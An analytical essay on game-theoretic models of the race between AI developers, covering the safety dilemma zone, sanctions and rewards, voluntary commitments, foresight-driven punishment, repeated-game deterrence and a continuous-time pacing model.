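*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers. In each round, a developer plays safe, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer needs W steps to finish, so one that always plays unsafe takes W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the two split if they tie. In every round, they also share a market income b in proportion to their speeds.

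The alignment tax here has two parts, the cost c and the lost speed. Speed matters far more in a short race because it determines who gets the prize.

A developer that plays unsafe throughout has probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe half the time, that probability is halved. An important assumption is that the setback does not transfer the prize to a careful rival.

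The two developers belong to a population of Z developers, who all race each other in pairs. Developers copy each other by pairwise comparison, mutation is rare, and fixation probabilities determine the share of time the population spends at each strategy. Passive compliers always play safe, defectors always play unsafe, and a third type starts safe and then repeats its rival's last move.

In the main example, c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5, B is 10,000 and W is 100. The prize is worth 100 per round to a careful winner, so the market income barely matters. Without it, the average payoffs per round are:

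| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 150 × (1 − p_r) | 75 × (1 − p_r) |

### Three zones

If everyone plays safe, each developer earns 50. If everyone plays unsafe, each earns 75 × (1 − p_r). Universal safety therefore pays better when the risk is above one third, or for any speed advantage when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Copying does not necessarily lead there. In a large population, safe play replaces unsafe play more easily than the reverse if its two payoffs in the table have the larger sum, which is the condition a + b > c + d from earlier. Here this means 50 > 225 × (1 − p_r), and in general

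p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half the prize against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

With s at 1.5, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Developers play unsafe below 33% and safe above 78%, and in both ranges they earn more by doing so. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all developers would earn more by playing safe but copying successful developers leads them to play unsafe. They recommend regulating only there. Adding the developers that repeat their rival's last move does not shift the boundaries, because a developer that plays unsafe gains half a step on them in the first round and keeps that lead to the finish.

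The lower boundary counts only developers' earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the other developer in the race, and the boundaries for short races stayed the same, but the comparison still leaves out harm to the public. If a setback also cost outsiders ten times the prize, unsafe play would be better overall only if the risk were below about 3%, while developers would keep playing unsafe up to 78%. The dilemma zone is therefore much wider than in the model for the kind of harm that worries people most about frontier AI.

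In a very long race, the problem can reverse. When W is a million, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and developers depend on their market income. If nobody detects unsafe play, developers as a group earn more by playing unsafe whenever the risk is below 50%, but those that repeat their rival's last move have the advantage over defectors once the risk exceeds 25%. Between these values, the model implies that risk-taking should be encouraged, again without counting harm to outsiders.

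### The same race with four developers

The upper boundary holds for a large population. Adding up the payoff differences in the fixation formula gives the exact condition for Z developers:

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2) / ((3Z − 2)s).

With s at 1.5, selection favours safe play above these risks:

| Developers | Risk needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 2 | 100% |

The lower boundary stays at 33% because it involves no copying, so the dilemma zone widens as the number of developers falls. A safe developer does well only against other safe developers, and it cannot race itself. If 50 of 100 developers are safe, each safe one faces a safe rival in 49 of its 99 races, but if two of four are safe, each faces a safe rival in only one of its three races.

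The boundaries also matter less when there are few developers, because chance plays a larger part. With only compliers and defectors in the population and a fairly weak selection strength of 0.01, the share of time at safety is:

| Risk of a setback | 100 developers | 4 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | almost 0% | 27% |
| 75% | 4% | 39% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 53% |

Crossing the boundary transforms a population of 100, but four developers at 90% risk are safe only about half the time.

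Even this calculation describes four developers running six separate two-way races, whereas frontier developers are closer to being in one race together. Han and colleagues studied races with more entrants and found that the upper boundary rises to 94% with five, because a larger group is more likely to include a defector, which then wins. But the five are drawn from a population of 100, so five careful developers sometimes race only each other, and the rest of the population can copy their success.

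That cannot happen if the whole industry is a single race. Safe developers win nothing while any developer is unsafe, and once all are safe, no unsafe developer is left to imitate them. Selection therefore favours unsafe play at any risk short of near certainty, as it does with two developers.

This result depends on the safe developer getting nothing when it loses. In a race between two developers, if the prize went to the safe one whenever its rival suffered a setback, selection would favour safety once the risk exceeded 60%. If the slower developer instead kept a fifth of the prize, the threshold would be 83%. What a careful developer can earn by coming second may therefore matter more than the number of developers.

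### Slowing down unsafe rivals

The first model had no punishers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added them a year later. A punisher plays safe, and when its rival has played unsafe, it slows the rival and, to some extent, itself. The paper's examples of punishment are reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, and refusing to collaborate.

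The fine and the punishment cost are both reductions in speed. If both are 1, the punisher stops moving and the defector slows from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. The defector still wins but takes three times as long, so it earns about a third as much per round. If both are at least 1.5, neither developer can finish, so nobody gets the prize.

Han and colleagues used 100 developers, the same prize and costs as before, and a selection strength of 0.01. For equal fines and costs, their condition and its equivalent for four developers racing in pairs give the risk above which punishers replace defectors more easily than the reverse:

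| Speed that each side loses | 100 developers | 4 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 87% |
| 1 | 60% | 72% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% | 33% |

A sanction can therefore work even when it hurts the punisher as much as its target, if it is severe enough. When every race between a punisher and a defector leaves both with nothing, the outcome depends on how well each type does against itself, and above 33% punishers do better. This holds for four developers as well as for a hundred.

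It does not carry over to a single race. If one punisher could halt three defectors and itself, none of them would win anything, and the punisher's payoff would be slightly lower than the defectors' because it still spends on safety. At the same selection strength, its strategy would take over about 25% of the time, no more often than by chance.

Sanctions that slow the defector much more than the punisher have the opposite problem. If punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the defector's by 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the defector at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishers then beat defectors even if unsafe play carries no risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, since developers would earn more by taking risks when the risk is below the lower boundary.

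As with fines, a developer gains from slowing a rival, careless or not, if it loses little by doing so. The 2020 paper mentions that developers might interfere for bad reasons, for example by launching a cyberattack to gain speed. But its model lets only safe developers interfere, and only with unsafe ones, the kind of restriction García and Traulsen criticise.

Second-order free-riding returns too, because passive compliers can drift in among the punishers and let defectors back in.

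Han and colleagues compared punishment with rewards, in which a safe developer gives up some speed to help another safe developer go faster. Developers that give rewards help safe play spread, although they remain rare because those that only receive rewards do better. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe play at least as well as rewards, except when rewards slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient a lot. Rewards never discouraged risk-taking where it was beneficial. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when a technology's risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high.

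### Punishing only broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way to punish without having to know the risk. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both do, and only a developer that breaks it can face a sanction. There are five strategies:

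- commit, keep the promise and punish a rival that breaks its own
- commit and keep the promise, but never punish
- commit and then play unsafe
- refuse to commit, but play safe anyway
- refuse to commit and play unsafe.

The second is the familiar second-order free-rider. Developers using either of the first two strategies play unsafe against anyone who refuses to commit, so a defector cannot exploit them by refusing.

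The population was again 100, with s at 1.5 and a selection strength of 1. Results were similar with selection strengths of 0.1 and 10. At low risk, most developers refused to commit and took risks openly. At moderate risk, punishers dominated. At high risk, most developers stayed safe without committing, which avoided the small cost of a commitment. Each outcome is the one that earns developers the most at that level of risk. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the punished developer. An outside institution could do the punishing instead, with similar results.

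The signatories of the White House Accord and the Paris Call face no such sanctions, and they do not threaten to abandon their own restraint if others stay out. In a population where developers race in pairs, carrying out that threat would cancel only the agreement in the pair where one developer refused, but in a single race among a few developers, one refusal would release everyone. If the companies that signed the Paris Call had followed this rule, the absence of Google and Meta would have ended their commitments.

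### Customers who check, and fines from a regulator

More recent work also models the people who use AI. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models 100 users and 100 developers, and represents the regulator only as a fine on unsafe products. Each user deals with a developer ten times. A developer earns 4 each time the user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.5. The user gains 4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and can pay to check whether the product is safe.

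If users adopt everything without checking, a safe developer earns 3.5 per interaction and an unsafe one earns 4 minus the fine, so safety is more profitable only if the fine is above 0.5. Users who check drop an unsafe developer after the first interaction, so it earns at most 0.4 per interaction on average, and safety is more profitable even without a fine. If checking is easy, it can therefore replace a regulator, at least for harms that customers notice and care about.

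Bashir and colleagues compared three ways behaviour might change. In a finite population with rare mutation, users who check less after seeing a developer behave safely did best when a check cost less than about 0.2. In an infinite population with a fine of only 0.1, developers became safe when checks were cheap, alternated between safe and unsafe when a check cost 0.5, and became unsafe when it cost 1, and users then stopped adopting their products. When users and developers learned by trial and error instead of imitation, safe development survived higher checking costs because several kinds of user remained in the population.

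Comparing 100 developers with infinitely many reveals little about four. Suppose that users adopt everything and the fine is 1, so that safe developers earn 0.5 more. At the selection strength of 0.1 that Bashir and colleagues use, 100 developers would be safe 99% of the time, but four would be safe only 54% of the time. A takeover needs 99 steps among 100 developers, so a small advantage adds up, but it needs only three steps among four, so luck has more influence. Developers in this model also do not compete with each other directly, since their earnings depend only on what users do, so none can gain an advantage by harming a rival.

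Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise this line of work, much of it Han's own, on two grounds in their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. Most of the models assume a winner-takes-all race, although open and proprietary systems may continue to coexist and developers may share safety tests. The models also leave out the social setting, such as whether users trust a product or how a scandal changes developers' incentives. Bashir and colleagues partly address the second criticism. The first criticism matters a great deal for a small industry, because safe play does so badly in a single race precisely when the loser gets nothing. Han, Leibo and colleagues do not identify the number of developers as a problem.

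### What the hundred developers stand for

In a summary of the research, Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes the population as "100 development teams" and gives AI companies and nations as examples. The other models use similar numbers:

| Model | Developers in the population | Developers in each race |
|---|---|---|
| Original race (2019) | 100 | 2, or a larger group such as 5 |
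| Sanctions and rewards (2020) | 100 | 2 |
| Races on networks (2020) | 100, 1,000 or 1,024 | 2 |
| Voluntary commitments (2021) | 100 | 2 |
| Users who check (2026) | 100, plus 100 users | no direct race |

All of these populations are finite, but none is small. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) studied races on networks, pointing out that some real firms compete in many markets and influence many others, while most have few connections. When a few developers had very many connections, unsafe play in short races became less common, and making the best-connected developers permanently safe reduced it further. In very long races, a single permanently safe developer among 1,000 was usually enough to make everyone safe if it had the most connections.

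This supports the most favourable reading of the models, in which the hundred or thousand developers are the whole AI industry and the frontier companies are its best-connected members. The original paper also describes a race for supremacy in one domain at a time, and there are many domains. Start-ups that make medical software or driving systems are numerous, compete in small groups and can learn from each other's successes and failures, so a population of 100 is reasonable for them.

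The network is not a useful model of the frontier companies themselves, because four companies that all compete with each other have no hubs. The benefit also largely disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections.

There is still a good case for using such models at the frontier. Han and colleagues argue that data on the risks of a new technology arrive only once people use it widely, by which time it is hard to control, so somebody has to reason about the rules in advance. The models allow this with few, explicit assumptions. They also show that an effective sanction can be a way of winning the race, which advocates of sanctions could easily miss. The central warning does not depend on having a hundred developers, because the lower boundary is the same for any number and the upper one rises as the number falls.

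### Copying and mutation in companies and states

The models assume that a developer can see how well a rival is doing, knows how the rival treats safety and adopts the same approach. Companies can see much more of each other's commercial success than of their internal safety work, and success has many causes besides a company's approach to safety. A company that copies the leader may copy its product plans or its spending on computing power without changing its own safety practices.

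Timing is a greater difficulty because a developer's payoff in these models is its average over a completed race, including the prize. Other developers can't learn that unsafe play won until the race is over, and they then copy the winner in the next one. This makes sense for a series of races to build a better coding tool or translation system. But if the prize is a lasting lead in the most powerful AI, there may be no next race, and developers would have to act on what they expect to happen.

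The papers also assume quite different strengths of selection, from 0.01 to 1. When one developer leads another by 50 a round, a typical gap in the original race, the follower copies it 62% of the time at a strength of 0.01 and 99% of the time at 0.1. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, fitted a version of the race model to the choices of people who played it in pairs. The best fit had a selection strength of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 5%, which is too high for the rare-mutation method in a population of 100. (*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has since applied the game to language models, with versions for two players and for larger groups.)

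For a company, a mutation might come from a new chief executive, an accident or a change in the law. The models treat mutations as independent and allow time for copying between them. But an accident or a new law affects every developer at once. When five American companies signed the White House Accord on the same day, they acted together rather than copying a successful rival or experimenting separately. Such joint moves can matter more than any change the standard model includes. In the worked example, punishment was far more likely to spread when two developers started it together.

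Replacement fits companies better than states. A company can fail, or a rival can buy it and impose its own policies. The United States and China will not replace each other in this way, so a model of two states must rely on imitation alone, and each state can imitate only the other.

### Long-run shares and a short history

The long-run share of time that developers are safe can be a poor guide to the next few years. In the race between four developers at a 75% risk, for example, they are safe 39% of the time. A safe newcomer takes over from defectors in 19% of attempts, and a defector takes over from safe developers in 29%. If each developer tries the other strategy once a decade and copying is fast, an unsafe industry stays unsafe for about 13 years on average and a safe one stays safe for about nine, so the 39% is an average over a cycle of about 22 years.

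Over three years, the starting point matters much more. An industry that starts unsafe has a 17% chance of being safe at the end, while one that starts safe has a 73% chance, and neither is close to 39%. More frequent experiments would shorten the cycle.

The long-run share still shows which practices selection favors, and it would suit a government that expected the same industry to exist for decades. For decisions about the next few years, the chance that a new practice spreads and the time it takes to spread are more useful.

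Some models include a deadline. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) considers users who choose between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that checks its own actions for harm, while a shared resource runs out. The harm-checking agent takes over in time only if there are enough users for selection to favour it, but not so many that the resource runs out first. The relevant number is how many users make independent comparisons, so a large community whose members all hear the same stories behaves like a small one. Likewise, AI developers that rely on the same investors and the same few safety tests might behave like an industry of two or three.

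## Punishment by players who look ahead

A player who looks ahead may punish a rival to change its future behaviour, whereas an imitator copies whatever recently earned the highest payoff. In many selection models, a defector that has been fined keeps defecting until it happens to copy someone else. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* separates two effects of punishment. Punishment lowers the target's payoff, which makes others less likely to copy the target, and it can persuade the target to start cooperating. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the second effect in 1992, but most models since have included only the first.

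### The leadership game

*Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) studies this motive in a two-player game. In each round, a subordinate decides whether to do something useful but burdensome, and a leader decides whether to inspect. For AI, the subordinate could be a developer deciding whether to follow the safety constraints, and the leader could be a stronger developer or a state that benefits from the subordinate's caution.

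Complying costs the subordinate t, after subtracting its own share of the benefit. The leader's share of the benefit is θb. Inspecting costs the leader h, and if it finds a breach it also pays k to impose a fine of f. With θb = 2, h = k = 0.5, and the tax and fine from the earlier examples (t = 1, f = 2), the payoffs are:

| | Leader inspects | Leader does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate complies | subordinate −1, leader 1.5 | subordinate −1, leader 2 |
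| Subordinate skips the constraints | subordinate −2, leader −1 | both 0 |

Within the round, inspecting always lowers the leader's payoff, by 0.5 if the subordinate is complying and by 1 if it is not, and it comes too late to change what the subordinate has just done. A subordinate that expects no inspection has no reason to comply. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right corner, where both earn nothing, even though the leader would earn 1.5 if it inspected and the subordinate complied.

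Now suppose that the leader gives weight ω to the next round and 1 − ω to the present one. It expects the subordinate to respond to its last action, complying after an inspection and skipping the constraints otherwise. An inspection today then brings in θb tomorrow, and the leader inspects if

ωθb > (1 − ω) × cost of inspecting today.

That cost is h if the subordinate is already complying and h + k if it is not, so there are two thresholds:

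- Enforcement becomes an equilibrium when ω is above h/(θb + h), which is 0.20 here.
- Non-enforcement stops being an equilibrium when ω is above (h + k)/(θb + h + k), which is 0.33.

When ω is between 0.20 and 0.33, both outcomes are equilibria. A leader with ω = 0.25 will keep inspecting a subordinate that complies, but will not start inspecting one that doesn't, because it would have to pay for the fine as well as the inspection.

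Whether such a leader ever starts depends on how large a change it considers. Perry and Gavrilets let the leader inspect in only some rounds. When ω is 0.25, a leader that inspects less than a third of the time and considers only slight changes will gradually stop inspecting. If it also considers large changes, it will switch to inspecting every time, because constant inspection keeps the subordinate compliant and the leader then spends nothing on imposing fines.

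These thresholds are low, because even at 0.33 the leader cares only half as much about the next round as about this one. But a round must last long enough for the subordinate to notice the fine and change its behaviour, which could take many months for a company retraining a model.

The game is also an awkward model of frontier AI because the leader has no constraints of its own to follow. The developer best able to police the others is probably the most advanced one, whose own carelessness would matter most, but in this game nobody inspects the leader. The subordinate earns −1 under enforcement and would prefer the careless equilibrium, where it earns zero.

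### Rules that fail, and whom leaders copy

Perry and Gavrilets tried several other ways of choosing a strategy. Under each of these the players end up doing nothing, apart from occasional mistakes:

- Best response: the leader does whatever pays most in the present round.
- Level-k reasoning: each player assumes that the other thinks one step less far ahead than it does, starting from somebody who acts at random.
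- Fictitious play: each player estimates from past rounds how often the other cooperates, and responds to that estimate.
- Reinforcement learning: each player repeats actions that paid well.

Level-k reasoning doesn't lead the leader to inspect, even though it involves reasoning about what the other player thinks. A level-k leader forms a belief about what the subordinate will do but treats that move as fixed, so not inspecting gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the belief is. A leader with foresight treats the subordinate's next move as something it can influence.

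Inspection did spread under one rule without foresight, in which leaders copy more successful leaders and subordinates respond to their own leader's last action. With the numbers above, a leader that always inspects earns 1.5 a round and one that never inspects earns nothing, so other leaders copy the one that inspects. When subordinates also learned by copying each other, at the same speed as the leaders, inspection died out. In earlier models, imitation could still work if leaders changed their strategies much more slowly than subordinates, because a leader then keeps up a policy that lowers its payoff at first until the policy has had time to take effect.

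These leaders copy the leaders of other pairs, and a leader that inspects is the only one to benefit from its subordinate's compliance. The frontier AI industry is a single group, so a developer that enforces cannot compare its results with those of a counterpart in a parallel industry. Its rivals also benefit equally from the compliance without carrying out inspections. Imitation therefore does little to encourage enforcement in one small industry, and enforcement has to come from foresight instead.

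### When several developers could punish

With one leader, nobody else can do the inspecting. In a group of possible punishers, each may wait for another to act.

*Collective Action Problem in Heterogeneous Groups with Punishment and Foresight* (Perry, Shrestha and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which groups overcame this problem when their members could look ahead to a limited extent. The groups faced challenges from nature or competed with neighbouring groups. More powerful members came to specialise in punishing, while weaker ones made most of the contributions. Foresight increased cooperation but did not necessarily raise payoffs, because enforcement can use up the gains from working together.

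*When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) calculates when punishing is worthwhile for the punisher alone. In a typical laboratory game, three players share a pot that the experimenter doubles, and a player can pay 1 to fine another player 3. If a defector responds by contributing enough to match the fine, it makes nine extra contributions, each worth about 0.67 to the punisher, who gets back 6 for the 1 spent. Roberts puts the return at 2 even if the target retaliates until both have lost the same amount. But the game has to last long enough for the punisher to collect the extra contributions.

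Each player may profit from fining a defector but still prefer that someone else do it. If one fine is enough to change the defector's behaviour, a second only lowers payoffs. In this case, Roberts expects some players to punish and others not to, with punishers making up about two thirds of the population for one common set of experimental values.

Frontier developers may all wait for someone else to punish a violation, but this is less likely in a small industry. Suppose that one developer has skipped the constraints, that a single fine would bring it back into compliance at a cost of 0.3 to the punisher, and that its return is worth 2 to each of the others. If the others choose independently, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting, which requires a 15% chance that nobody else acts. With three possible punishers, each waits 39% of the time and all three wait 6% of the time.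 With nine, all of them wait 12% of the time. With only one, the problem disappears because there is nobody else to wait for.

### Deterrence in a repeated game

Developers can choose who punishes rather than leave it to chance. In a repeated game, the same players meet each round and can base their actions on everything that has happened, including whether a player imposed a fine that was due.

The central result is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version in which players must be willing to carry out every threat when the time comes. If the game has no fixed end and players care enough about the future, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on it. With three or more players, the proof also assumes that one player can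 be rewarded without rewarding the others equally.

How much is "enough" depends on the punishment. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on next year compared with this year, so that a δ of 0.5 corresponds to an ω of 0.33. Suppose that n developers keep to the constraints on the understanding that anyone who skips them will receive a fine from each of its rivals the following year. Skipping them saves t now and costs (n − 1)f a year later. The threat deters a breach if

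t ≤ δ(n − 1)f.

With t = 1 and f = 2, deterrence requires a δ of at least 50% with two developers, 17% with four, and 6% with ten. More rivals make deterrence easier because their fines add up. If each developer instead divides a fixed sanction among its rivals, the condition is t ≤ δf, so the minimum δ stays at 50% for any number of developers.

The punishment cost k does not appear in this condition because nobody has to impose a fine while the threat works. Among imitators, the willingness to punish could then disappear through drift, as in the selection models. Planners, however, have a reason to remain willing, provided each expects the others to punish when needed.

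### Punishing a developer that will not punish

Once a breach has happened, a developer must pay k to fine the offender. It might still do so for the same reason that the leader inspects: the offender will stay careless until somebody fines it. If one developer's caution is worth v a year to each rival, imposing the fine is worthwhile when k ≤ δv. This reason is weak when three rivals are all supposed to impose fines, since two fines may change the offender's behaviour as well as three would.

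The other possible reason is fear. Suppose that the developers treat a failure to fine as a breach in its own right. A developer that refuses saves k this year, and next year receives a fine from each third party. Leaving out itself and the original offender, there are n − 2 of these, so carrying out the fine is worthwhile if

k ≤ δ(n − 2)f.

With k = 0.3, the minimum values of δ are:

| Developers | To deter a breach | To make a developer carry out its fine |
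|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | impossible |
| 3 | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 17% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 6% | 2% |

A developer could also refuse to fine and skip its own safety work in the same year. Doing both would save it 1.3, but among four developers it would bring at least two fines of 2 each, so a δ of 33% is enough to prevent it.

With two developers, n − 2 is zero, so no third party remains to punish a developer that fails to punish the other. This kind of enforcement is therefore unavailable if the United States and China are the only two players.

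Fudenberg and Maskin solve the two-player case by having both players punish each other for a set time after any breach and then return to normal. If either deviates during that time, the punishment starts again. In the example, each developer would keep to the constraints for a year while fining the other, at a total cost to itself of f + k = 2.3 on top of the usual tax. A developer that does neither saves 1.3 now but brings on another such year, so both carry out the punishment if δ is at least 1.3/2.3, or 57%. Two states can therefore deter each other, but they have to care much more about the future than four developers would, and the innocent one loses as much as the guilty one.

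With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin reward players for punishing. The others hold the offender to its worst payoff long enough to cancel its gain, and afterwards the punishers receive slightly more than they otherwise would. This requires that players' payoffs can vary separately. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players always receive the same payoff, and no threat can push it as low as the folk theorem would otherwise allow. An industry would have this problem if its only possible penalty were a disaster that struck every member equally, but not if a lawsuit or a withdrawn contract could penalize one developer alone.

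Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that players can enforce punishments without an endless series of threats, in which those who fail to fine are fined, those who fail to fine them are fined, and so on. Such a series can be a serious difficulty if each punishment has to be harsher than the last, because harsher means longer, and players give little weight to losses in the distant future. A plan needs only one path for normal times and one punishment path for each player, which follows any breach by that player, large or small, including a failure to punish someone else. If the player resists its punishment, the punishment starts again. Four developers need five paths in all, which could fit into a short agreement.

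### Threats that everyone would rather drop

A threat can pass all these tests and still fail if the developers talk to each other. Suppose one of two developers has broken the constraints, and a year of mutual fines is due. Both would be better off if they agreed to cancel the fines. If the offender expects that agreement before it breaks the constraints, the threat will not deter it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore add a requirement for games with two players. No stage of the plan, including a punishment, may be worse for both players than another stage. They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its victim −1. Threatening to defect forever fails the test, since both would rather return to earning 2. A punishment that passes the test is for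 the offender to cooperate for a while as the victim defects. The victim then earns 3, more than it would get by forgiving, and the offender accepts −1 because resisting would restart the punishment.

This remedy is unpleasant for safety work, because the injured developer would be compensated by being careless for a year while the offender stayed careful. Compensation in money would be better. In the running example, the punisher loses 0.3 and the offender loses 2, so both have reason to call off the fine. If part of the offender's 2 went to the punisher as damages, the punisher would want to impose the fine.

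The number of players matters too. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, extends the requirement to any number of countries. These countries have no separate fines and can punish only by suspending their own cooperation, while the offender makes amends by cooperating alone. Suppose that each country's effort is worth v to every country. The punishers receive v while the punishment lasts and (n − 1)v − t if they forgive. They prefer to punish only if

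n ≤ 2 + t/v.

Two players can always meet this condition. For four, t must be at least 2v, and cooperation is worth having only if t is below 3v. Four developers that could punish only by abandoning their own safety work could therefore sustain an agreement only if the tax took at least two thirds of what each gained from the others' caution. Barrett gives an example in which 150 countries can all cooperate, but each gives up 149 to gain 150. When cooperation is more valuable, punishers lose more by suspending it, so they forgive sooner.

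Barrett also distinguishes complying with an agreement from joining one. Suppose five countries always honour what they sign, cooperating costs 4, and each country that cooperates gives all five a benefit of 3. Only two will join. Each signatory earns 2 and each outsider earns 6, and a third country's payoff would fall from 6 to 5 if it signed. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating too. Even perfect compliance with the Paris Call would not give Google or Meta a reason to sign it.

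Renegotiation may be less of a threat among companies than among states. Barrett points out that firms may be unable to negotiate openly where the law forbids them to cooperate, which makes the assumption that they will negotiate a better outcome less convincing. Competition law could stop AI companies from agreeing to forgive each other, but it could also stop them from agreeing on the fines.

### Too many equilibria

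The folk theorem allows equilibria in which four developers all keep to the constraints, all skip them forever, take turns skipping them, or obey some pointless rule. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Boyd and Richerson found the same in an evolutionary model, where punishers can stabilise any behaviour once they also punish those who fail to punish. For example, four developers could use the same fines of 2 to keep each other from publishing safety research.

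Repeated-game theory thus shows what patient developers could do, but doesn't predict that they will do it. Barrett complains that it cannot explain why countries don't always cooperate. Much depends on what each developer expects of the others, so even a voluntary text may help. Rivals could recognise when a developer lacks the controls that the White House Accord describes, so those that wanted to punish carelessness would at least start with a common definition of it.

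### Breaches that nobody sees

The calculations above assume that rivals notice every breach and never accuse anyone wrongly. If they detect a share m of breaches and wrongly accuse a careful developer with probability e, a breach adds only m − e to the chance of a fine, and the deterrence condition becomes

t ≤ δ(m − e)(n − 1)f.

With four developers, a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% raise the minimum δ from 17% to 42%. Even when everyone behaves, false alarms would cost each careful developer an average of 0.6 a year in undeserved fines, more than half as much as the tax itself. Heavier fines would make up for poor detection but would also make false alarms more expensive, whereas better monitoring reduces both problems.

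### When the future runs out

If everyone knows which year is the last, nobody has reason to behave well in it, because no fine can follow. The threat of a fine then can't deter anyone in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. They also prove that players can avoid this outcome in a long game if each sees even a small chance of facing someone who will punish regardless of self-interest. Rational players then behave well for most of the game, since the punishment might be real.

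An uncertain end does less damage. If the industry has a 30% chance of ending each year, δ falls by 30%, and a developer that would otherwise weigh next year's payoff at 90% of this year's weighs it at 63%. That is still well above the 33% that four developers need in the example.

A race with a decisive winner is much harder to police, because the winner may no longer have to fear anyone. Suppose that skipping the constraints gives a developer a probability p of winning outright within the year, that careful developers have no such chance, and that winning is worth B and makes the winner immune to fines. The threat then deters a breach only if

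t + pB ≤ (1 − p)δ(n − 1)f.

With four developers, a δ of 90% and a p of 10%, B can be at most about 39 years' worth of the alignment tax. If p is 20%, the limit falls to about 17. A company that expects a lasting lead in the most powerful AI could easily value it at more than that. Doubling the fines would raise the limits to about 87 and 38, but that might still be too little, and it would have no effect on a developer that had already won. Sanctions would have to take effect before a developer wins, for example by cutting a careless developer off from computing power it still needs to buy. How much time rivals would have to act depends on how the race unfolds, which continuous-time race models describe.

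## Forward-looking models of the frontier AI race

In two economic models from the autumn of 2026, developers choose how fast to advance by weighing the profits of leading against the risk of a disaster that would ruin them all. They do not imitate one another or pay to fine rivals. One of the economists, Drew Fudenberg, also co-wrote the 2004 paper that adapted the Moran process to games in finite populations.

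### A race against a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two developers. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or public institutions, rises at a rate g between 0 and 1 that neither developer can change.

There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it doesn't depend on the other developer's capability. So if two developers are level and only one slows down, it falls behind without making anyone safer.

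A developer with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β.

Each developer's profit grows at rate α from its own progress and shrinks at rate β from its rival's. When both race, their profits grow at α − β. Both discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing:

- In the racing profile, both developers go at full speed whatever has happened.
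- In the pacing profile, developers that are level race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed g. If one is ahead, the other races until it catches up, and the leader chooses the best time to wait for it.

Developers that are level with each other but already above the threshold pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting would do them more harm than good. In that case they race even under the pacing profile, so adopting it late may not restrain them.

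### When each way of playing can last

Suppose that the developers are level and exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race forever.

Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard grows as the race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. It divides the possible cases into three:

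| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | only racing |
| Between the two values | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | only pacing |

The upper boundary is the hazard above which a leader at the threshold prefers to pace even if its rival is certain to race. By pacing, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is the alignment tax in this model. If both developers pace, each gives up the same growth but gets (1 − g)β back, because its rival is weaker too. Pacing is therefore worthwhile at a lower hazard when both do it. Between the boundaries, each developer wants to pace only if the other does.

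In one example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each developer gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that paces while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it races too, and both stay in a race they would rather leave.

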